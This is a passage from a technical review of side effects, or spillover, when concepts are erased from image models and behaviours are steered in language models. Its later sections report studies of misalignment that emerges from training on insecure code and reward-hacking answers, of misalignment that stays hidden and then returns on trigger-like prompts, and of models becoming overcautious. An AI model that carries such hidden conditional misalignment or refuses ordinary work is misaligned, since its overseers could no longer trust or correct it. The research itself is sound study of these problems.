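| 2 | 1% | 49% | 42% | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 0% | 52% | 43% | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 0% | 58% | 46% | 2.0 | 10.0 |

The unavoidable shift grows only while the target is disappearing. Increasing the strength from 3 to 4 removes no more of the target but adds three points of excess shift. Ong and colleagues tested five strengths for each behaviour and fitted a straight line to the scores, so each estimate used all five.

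Language models that reason before answering also need to be tested with reasoning both on and off. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers barely changed until that share reached 90%. With reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the share grew. Measurements of the model's activations, similar to persona vectors, also changed steadily. An audit that uses only one reasoning setting could therefore miss a large shift.

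### The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark

Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The benchmark covers 33 targets, including celebrities, artists' styles, cartoon characters and unsafe content, with about 16,000 prompts for each. It has six dimensions:

- Faithfulness covers how often the target still appears and how good the pictures look.
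- Alignment measures how well pictures match their prompts.
- Pinpoint-ness measures whether the model can still draw concepts similar to the target.
- Multilingual robustness tests whether prompts in five other languages bring the target back.
- Attack robustness tests prompts optimised to bring it back.
- Efficiency covers computing time, memory and storage.

Pinpoint-ness is the most direct measure of spillover. To measure it, the researchers chose the 100 words from the WordNet dictionary that CLIP rated most similar to each target and generated ten pictures of each word. Selective alignment, one part of alignment, also matters because it measures whether the other things in a prompt still appear when the prompt names the target. General image quality and alignment help identify broad damage.

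| Method | Target still appears | Similar concepts drawn | Other requested things drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 59.2% | 56.4% |
| UCE | 25.0% | 53.5% | 57.7% |
| AC | 30.1% | 52.8% | 60.1% |
| SLD | 22.8% | 50.2% | 56.9% |
| Receler | 8.6% | 31.6% | 49.7% |
| MACE | 14.8% | 30.6% | 56.6% |
| ESD | 14.3% | 26.0% | 54.8% |
| SA | 17.3% | 13.1% | 50.8% |

No method was best on every measure. The three methods that best preserved similar concepts left the target in more than a fifth of pictures. SA removed less of the target than Receler and preserved far fewer similar concepts, so a large part of its damage was avoidable.

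Four methods slightly increased the share of other requested things that appeared in the pictures. Moon and colleagues suggest that a picture without the target has fewer elements to combine, which makes the others easier to draw. If so, even perfect removal would cause some of the increase.

In one case, the researchers erased Pikachu, the yellow cartoon character. The share of banana prompts that produced a banana then fell from 80% to 20% with ESD and to 10% with Receler, and MACE produced bananas of the wrong colour. Each percentage comes from only ten pictures, so the smaller changes in this test mean little.

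The benchmark measures whether requested concepts disappear, so it cannot detect an attribute that appears more often without being requested. The image tests SEE and EMMA cover some of these cases, namely attribute leakage and changes in how models draw people by default.

Detector errors also make spillover harder to detect. The automatic detector for cartoon characters was correct about 83% of the time. If it were equally accurate on pictures with and without the character, a real five-point change would appear as only 3.3 points, and detecting that change would take about 3,600 pictures per model instead of 1,600.

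### Benchmarks for steering language models

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on three main models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered the models to reduce refusals, hallucination or bias, then measured effects on other behaviours using 18 datasets. Their side-effect score is:

√[average of (score after steering − score before)²]

Social behaviours such as sycophancy were the most vulnerable, with losses of up to 76%, while the average side effect on reasoning stayed below 2%. Steering against hallucination also changed how often models agreed with political statements, by as much as 25% towards the right in one case and 28% towards the left in another.

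Squaring the changes stops opposite effects from cancelling, but it also discards their direction. A score of 10 could mean that everything rose by 10 points, that everything fell by 10 or that the changes were mixed. Sampling noise makes the score positive even when nothing has changed, so the score needs a null test for comparison.

### Errors that mislead

An average can hide a change in only a few attributes. In Kaplan's preliminary test of seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not change even though two of the seven had clearly shifted. Laria and colleagues found the same problem in images. After SPM removed nudity from an image model, the FID between the original and edited models' pictures was only 3.6, but in a test based on the model's pictures, accuracy on one class of everyday images fell by 18.9 points.

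Testing many attributes produces false alarms. With 100 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold and no real changes, an auditor should expect five significant results. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries among the reported ones. It ranks m results from the smallest p-value to the largest, finds the last one that satisfies the following condition, and accepts it and all those above it:

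p ≤ 0.05 × rank / m

Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.045, with the other five above 0.05. Five look significant before correction, but only the first three pass the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Holm's method, which limits the chance of even one false positive, accepts only the first. Benjamini–Hochberg is better suited to finding candidates that the auditor will test again than to supporting a final claim, for which Holm's method is the better choice.

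Some scores combine different quantities. StereoSet's combined score, for instance, mixes bias with coherence. Kempf and colleagues found a similar problem in scores for open-ended comparisons, which can mix how often a difference appears with how reliably it identifies the right model. If the score is the share of correct judgements minus the share of wrong ones, it equals:

frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

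A difference that appears in 3.4% of answers and always identifies the right model scores 0.034. A difference that appears in every answer but identifies the right model only 51.7% of the time gets the same score, though it would be little better than a coin toss. The harmful financial advice in the experiment was a difference of the first kind.

The judge may also share a bias with the suppression method. If suppression changes the mix of outputs, the judge's errors may not cancel in a before-and-after comparison. This limits Kaplan's argument that errors cancel if they are the same before and after the change. Suppose no reply is toxic, but a toxicity classifier flags 30% of replies in African American English and 5% of those in standard English. If suppression reduces the dialect's share of replies from 20% to 5%, measured toxicity falls from 10% to about 6.3%, although the classifier's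 error rates have not changed. The loss of dialect then looks like a successful reduction in toxicity.

A second AI judge helps only if it makes different errors from the first. The two judges that Ong and colleagues used agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But when one of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the first judge's scores, the correlation between their ratings and that judge's reached the required 0.70 on only four behaviours. Each comparison used 20 answers, and a language model had drafted the human ratings. Having several people independently rate a sample of outputs, including people who speak the dialect or belong to the group concerned, would be a stronger check.

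## How to limit spillover

The right remedy depends on the cause of the spillover. If a filter has changed the mix of training data, developers can reweight the remaining data, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 2. If a toxicity classifier has learned to penalise a dialect, they can correct its labels. But if the spillover comes from the penalty itself or from overlap between concepts, they have to change the suppression method.

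### Specifying the desired result

Most erasure methods push a model away from the target without defining where it should end up. For TILDE, George and colleagues started by defining the distribution they wanted. Of all the distributions that make the target rare enough, they chose the one closest to the original model's:

minimise the average of KL(p_new ‖ p_old), subject to: average of E(x) ≤ δ

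KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero if they are identical. E(x) is a score for how strongly a picture x shows the target, and δ is the highest average score allowed. For a prompt y, the solution is:

p_new(x | y) = p_old(x | y) × e^(−βE(x)), rescaled to add up to one

Here β is the suppression strength, which must be higher when δ is lower. Pictures with no sign of the target score zero, so their relative proportions stay the same, as ideal erasure requires.

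In the café example, suppose E is 1 for pictures with a cigarette and 0 for the rest. At β = 3, cigarettes fall from 20% of pictures to 1.2%, leather jackets fall from 30% to 23.0%, and phones rise from 25% to 29.7%. The changes in jackets and phones are exactly the unavoidable shift for removing that many cigarettes.

This result depends on an accurate score. If the detector also gave every non-smoker in a leather jacket a score of 0.2, jackets would fall to 14%. TILDE uses CLIP to measure how similar a picture is to short descriptions of the target. CLIP can easily make such mistakes, so TILDE sets scores below a threshold to zero. When George and colleagues erased Pikachu without a threshold, the model succeeded on only 8% of prompts for related characters and 49% of unrelated prompts. With the threshold, those rates were 76% and 88%.

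The recommended threshold is about the 90th to 95th percentile of similarity among harmless pictures, so 5–10% of them still receive a penalty. These are the harmless pictures most similar to the target, and probably include many with its correlated attributes.

TILDE trains a small set of added weights so that the model samples pictures in proportion to their probabilities under the desired distribution. Simply rewarding the model for pictures without Pikachu reduced success on unrelated prompts to 33%, which George and colleagues attribute to the model producing only a few kinds of safe picture.

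The table compares TILDE with three other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In each cell, the first figure is the share of pictures without the target, and the second is the success rate on related concepts.

| Method | Objects | Characters | Styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 62% / 87% | 92% / 57% | 29% / 93% |
| CA | 61% / 91% | 97% / 59% | 86% / 72% |
| DUO | 91% / 76% | 97% / 46% | 56% / 49% |
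| TILDE | 97% / 72% | 99% / 64% | 88% / 76% |

For characters and styles, TILDE removed more than CA and preserved more. For objects, it removed the most of these four methods but preserved the least. Dogs were especially difficult, as TILDE removed 94% of them but its success on related concepts was only 59%. Dogs were also the most entangled target in Wang and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

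TILDE's definition is less useful for prompts that name the target, because the ideal distribution would contain only the few pictures in which the original model failed to draw it. When George and colleagues erased bananas, TILDE's pictures for banana prompts had a CLIP score of 22.6. DUO removed bananas about as often but scored 29.4, so TILDE may have lost more of the rest of the prompt. Training TILDE takes three to five hours per concept on one A100, a data-centre chip, but generation is no slower afterwards.

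### Protecting correlated concepts

Many methods add a second term to the training loss to keep selected concepts unchanged:

L = L_suppress + λ × average of ‖ε_new(x, c) − ε_old(x, c)‖²

The average covers the concepts c in a retain set. For each one, the loss compares the noise that the edited and original models predict in an unfinished picture x. A higher λ protects these concepts more strongly but may weaken the suppression.

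A random retain set usually misses the concepts at risk. Suppose a model knows 10,000 concepts and an edit would seriously damage 20 of them. A random set of 50 has about a 10% chance of including any of the 20. The choice of set made a large difference when SPARE erased "football field", but mattered less for TILDE. Adding unrelated prompts to TILDE's training raised success on characters related to Pikachu from 76% to 82%, and adding related prompts raised it to 84%.

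Choosing concepts by similarity can also miss correlated attributes. The words closest to "nudity" include "naked", which developers want to suppress too, whereas the concept they need to protect may be "person". Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, propose a method called ReCARE that chooses the retain set from pictures of the target:

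1. The original model generates 500 pictures of the target.
2. CLIP finds the 50 words in its vocabulary that best match each picture, and the method keeps the 100 words that occur most often.
3. It sorts these words into six clusters and discards the cluster closest to the target and the one furthest from it.
4. It removes any remaining words that are still too close to the target, which leaves about 40 to 70.

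ReCARE uses these words in both parts of the loss. The retain term keeps the model's response to them unchanged. The suppression term trains the model to respond to the target as the original model responds to the retained words, with the direction associated with the target subtracted from that response.

Kim and colleagues tested one co-occurring concept for each of three targets: people for nudity, stars for Van Gogh's style and fresh water for the tench, a fish. They prompted each model for the co-occurring concept and counted how often CLIP ranked it above 80 unrelated labels. They also ran an attack that learns a new input to bring the target back.

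| Method | Nudity after attack | Person | Stars | Fresh water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 97% | 89% | 95% |
| ESD | 53.4% | 89% | 77% | 83% |
| AdvUnlearn | 65.5% | 36% | 76% | 66% |
| AGE | 27.3% | 79% | 75% | 95% |
| STEREO | 19.6% | 11% | 31% | 62% |
| ReCARE | 11.1% | 94% | 90% | 97% |

These results show severe joint suppression under some methods, especially STEREO, and very little under ReCARE. Two methods not in the table, MACE and SPM, preserved people slightly better than ReCARE, but the attack recovered nudity in 61.8% of MACE's pictures and 38.4% of SPM's. AGE's high score for fresh water is misleading because tench still appeared in 63.8% of its pictures.

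The filtering steps helped. Without them, the score for people fell to 88% and the attack succeeded 27.1% of the time, because the retain set protected words close to nudity. Increasing λ did not reliably improve protection. Raising it from 1 to 1.5 lowered the score for people from 94% to 82% and almost tripled the attack's success rate.

People's counts of the concepts agreed well with the CLIP scores (a correlation of 0.905). However, Kim and colleagues write that AdvUnlearn remained the weakest method when they checked the results with SigLIP, another image-text model, but their table gives it the highest score, 0.80, compared with 0.40 for ReCARE. Each test covers only one word, so the tests do not show how well ReCARE protects attributes outside its retain set.

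Guessing which concepts co-occur with the target may not be enough. In a preliminary experiment, the team changed the words that STEREO used to preserve other concepts, then measured how often a detector found a person in images generated from the prompt "A person". The rate was 68% with co-occurring concepts that GPT-5 suggested, such as beaches and yoga, compared with 71% with a general English word list and 44% with ImageNet class names. Using the word "person" gave 64% and "figure" gave 92%, so even near-synonyms can give very different results. Building ReCARE's word list and training the model take about half an hour in total on an H100 chip.

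### Removing only what is specific to the target

A retain set can also change the direction that an edit removes. To spare the features that the target shares with the retained concepts, Upman and colleagues replace the target's vector t with:

d = (C + γI)⁻¹ t

The matrix C records how strongly the retained concepts' vectors point in each direction, and I is the identity matrix. The directions in which those vectors point most strongly shrink the most. A large γ makes the method behave like ordinary subtraction.

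Suppose the target is the cartoon character Snoopy, with the vector (0.8, 0.6). The first coordinate is specific to Snoopy, and the second represents a cartoon look. If C is 0 for the first coordinate and 1 for the second, and γ is 0.5, the new direction is (1.6, 0.4), or (0.97, 0.24) after scaling to length 1. For another character with the vector (0, 1), ordinary subtraction reduces the cartoon coordinate from 1 to 0.64, but subtraction along the new direction reduces it only to 0.94. Snoopy's own vector becomes about (−0.09, 0.38), losing its specific part but keeping much of the cartoon look.

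When Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the FID between Mickey Mouse pictures before and after the edit was 4.43, compared with 5.72 for the same kind of edit along the original direction. Erasure also improved slightly. But when they erased Snoopy and Mickey together, Mickey's CLIP score fell only from 26.57 to 22.55, compared with 19.93 under the older method. The new method requires no training and adds a small calculation before generation. They tested it on similar characters, artists and celebrities, but not on attributes that merely co-occur with the target.

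### Choosing a replacement

Methods that map the target to another concept can cause less damage if the replacement is well chosen. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* compares seven replacements for one concept in each of five groups, such as dogs and vehicles. A synonym caused the least damage to other concepts but erased the target least effectively. An unrelated concept did about as much damage as an empty prompt. The best replacement was a closely related concept, such as a Clumber spaniel for an English springer.

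Its proposed method, AGE, searches for such a replacement during training. Let e be the target, r a possible replacement, and ε_new and ε_old the noise predictions of the edited and original models. The search chooses the r that maximises:

‖ε_new(e) − ε_old(r)‖² + λ‖ε_new(r) − ε_old(r)‖²

Training then changes the model's weights to minimise the same quantity. The first term rules out synonyms, because they would give nearly the same prediction as the target. The second term favours concepts that the edit is currently damaging, which are usually close to the target. AGE can also mix several replacements.

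In one test, each method had to erase five kinds of object at once while preserving five others. A classifier listed the preserved object among its top five guesses for 95.6% of AGE's pictures, compared with 97.6% for the original model, 79.9% for the next best method and 49.5% for UCE. AGE removed slightly less of the targets than most of the other methods, and it does not work equally well in every case, as the tench result shows.

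Using a close replacement also makes the replacement's correlated attributes more common, an effect these scores do not measure. If every request for an English springer produces a Clumber spaniel, the model draws more Clumber spaniels and more of whatever usually appears with them. Developers should therefore check the replacement's correlated attributes as well as the target's.

### Describing the target with many prompts

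A single keyword may be a poor description of what developers want to remove. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a set of prompts that place the target in different situations. To erase Barack Obama, for example, training maps "Barack Obama waving" to "a man waving". Since both prompts include waving, the model learns to change the person's identity without changing the action. The researchers call this Diversified Unlearning and add it to existing erasure methods.

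UCE needs a different version because it directly edits the model's response to a prompt's vectors, so using a whole prompt that mentions waving could erase waving too. This version mixes a small amount of other concepts, such as "an actor", into the vectors for the celebrity's name. The target makes up 99.9% of the mixture, and reducing that to 90% almost halved the preservation score.

The table shows results after ten celebrities were erased at once. A vision-language model rated how closely the pictures resembled the requested person, so a good method scores low for erased celebrities and high for others.

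| Method | Erased celebrities, keyword → many prompts | Other celebrities, keyword → many prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11.8% → 5.5% | 31.7% → 46.2% |
| AP | 13.6% → 6.1% | 15.0% → 51.2% |
| ACE | 29.5% → 13.5% | 76.7% → 75.1% |
| UCE | 4.5% → 2.8% | 31.4% → 24.4% |

Every method erased the targets more thoroughly. ESD and AP also preserved other celebrities much better, but UCE preserved fewer of them on this measure. When the target was nudity, detected exposed body parts fell from 377 to 212 with ESD and from 355 to 172 with AP, but rose from 39 to 49 with ACE.

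Most methods used 20 prompts per target, which a language model wrote and a recognition model checked. Performance was stable with 5 to 50 prompts for the one celebrity tested, but very detailed prompts weakened erasure. Pham and colleagues attribute this to other people, actions and scenery in the prompt diluting the signal about the target. They measured effects on other celebrities and general image quality, but not whether actions such as waving became more or less common.

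### Keeping a trait from becoming a default

A language model can learn an unwanted trait along with a useful one when its training data contains both. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes how to prevent this by asking for the unwanted trait during training and removing the request afterwards. Preventative steering works similarly but adds a vector to the model's activations instead of an instruction to the prompt.

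Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on the unmodified data learned to do both. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was to capitalise instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish without capitals.

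The likely reason is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. In the softmax calculation used earlier for penalties, a training step that makes an output more likely raises its score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its current probability. If the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1%, this factor is 0.99. If the instruction has already raised the probability to 95%, the factor is 0.05, so training does much less to make Spanish the default.

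Tan and colleagues also tested models trained on insecure code, on answers that exploited flaws in grading, and on unusual tastes in art and music. All three datasets made the models more broadly misaligned. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this effect, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data. For insecure code, a similar-looking instruction that did not mention the bad behaviour did not help.

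In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether the technique could stop a model from learning a misleading cue. They trained Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance was positive and every other review was neutral or negative. The test data reversed this correlation. Telling the model during training to give higher ratings to reviews about ambiance recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading cue. Instructions about an unrelated cue, such as shoe size, worked much less well.

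The instruction's wording matters a great deal. In a test of sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the instruction that, before training, most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour. In four tests, how strongly an instruction did this correlated with its effectiveness at 0.57 to 0.90. The rule failed for one base model because none of the instructions produced the behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports a similar problem, in that models often did not follow instructions to give bad medical advice, perhaps because they refused harmful requests.

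Later work found that inoculation can hide a trait without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested models whose training data could lead them to identify as Hitler. After training with one inoculation prompt, the models never identified as Hitler by default, but they did so 90% of the time when given the same prompt again. Close paraphrases also brought the behaviour back.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a related method that ties unwanted behaviour to a newly invented token. On tests similar to the training data, the misalignment rate rose from 21% with the default prompt to 51% when the prompt mentioned quarantine. On less similar tests, it rose from 17% to 37%. Even telling the model that it was not in the marked environment often produced misaligned behaviour. An audit of an inoculated model therefore needs to include prompts that resemble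 those used in training.

Developers can add the instruction only to examples that show the unwanted trait, but they have to identify those examples accurately. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) found that missing some of them made the trait more common under ordinary prompts, at every error rate tested. Mistakenly adding the instruction to harmless examples had a comparatively small effect.

Inoculation could in principle limit the effect of refusal training on persona. Developers could add an instruction such as "A strict policy applies in this conversation" to the refusal examples, so that the model doesn't learn caution as a general trait. Neither Tan et al. nor Wichers et al. tested this. If caution, like other inoculated traits, can return when a prompt resembles the training instruction, the model might become overcautious whenever a user mentions a policy.

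### Comparing the remedies

The table includes the remedies above and three from earlier sections.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Cost | Main weakness | Tested on correlated attributes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting data | Changed training data | An extra classifier and fine-tuning | Restores old imbalances | Yes, gender words in captions |
| Correcting dialect labels | Biased classifier | Translating and checking text | Some corrections are wrong | Yes, but only in the classifier |
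| Selecting DPO pairs | Misdirected penalty | Discards most of the data | Fails if too many pairs remain | No, only refusal rates |
| TILDE | Undefined result of the penalty | 3–5 hours per concept | Damages some similar objects | No, similar and unrelated concepts |
| ReCARE | Shared representations | About half an hour per concept | Only one word tested per target | Yes, when the prompt requests them |
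| Upman and colleagues' direction | Shared representations | A small calculation | Weaker erasure of some targets | No, only similar concepts |
| AGE | Poor choice of replacement | Fine-tuning with a search | Sometimes leaves the target | No, mostly other objects and styles |
| Diversified Unlearning | Narrow description of the target | About 20 prompts per target | Mixed results with UCE and ACE | No, similar concepts and general quality |
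| Inoculation prompting | Traits learned together | An added instruction | Similar prompts bring the trait back | Yes, pairs of traits and a misleading cue |

Like the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark, most tests of the image methods check only for things that a prompt requests. Even ReCARE's test shows only that the model still draws people, not whether the mix of men and women has changed.

The attribute leakage test in SEE would be a useful addition. TILDE's definition supports the earlier suggestion to compare that test's results, as a control, with pictures from the original model that lack the erased object.
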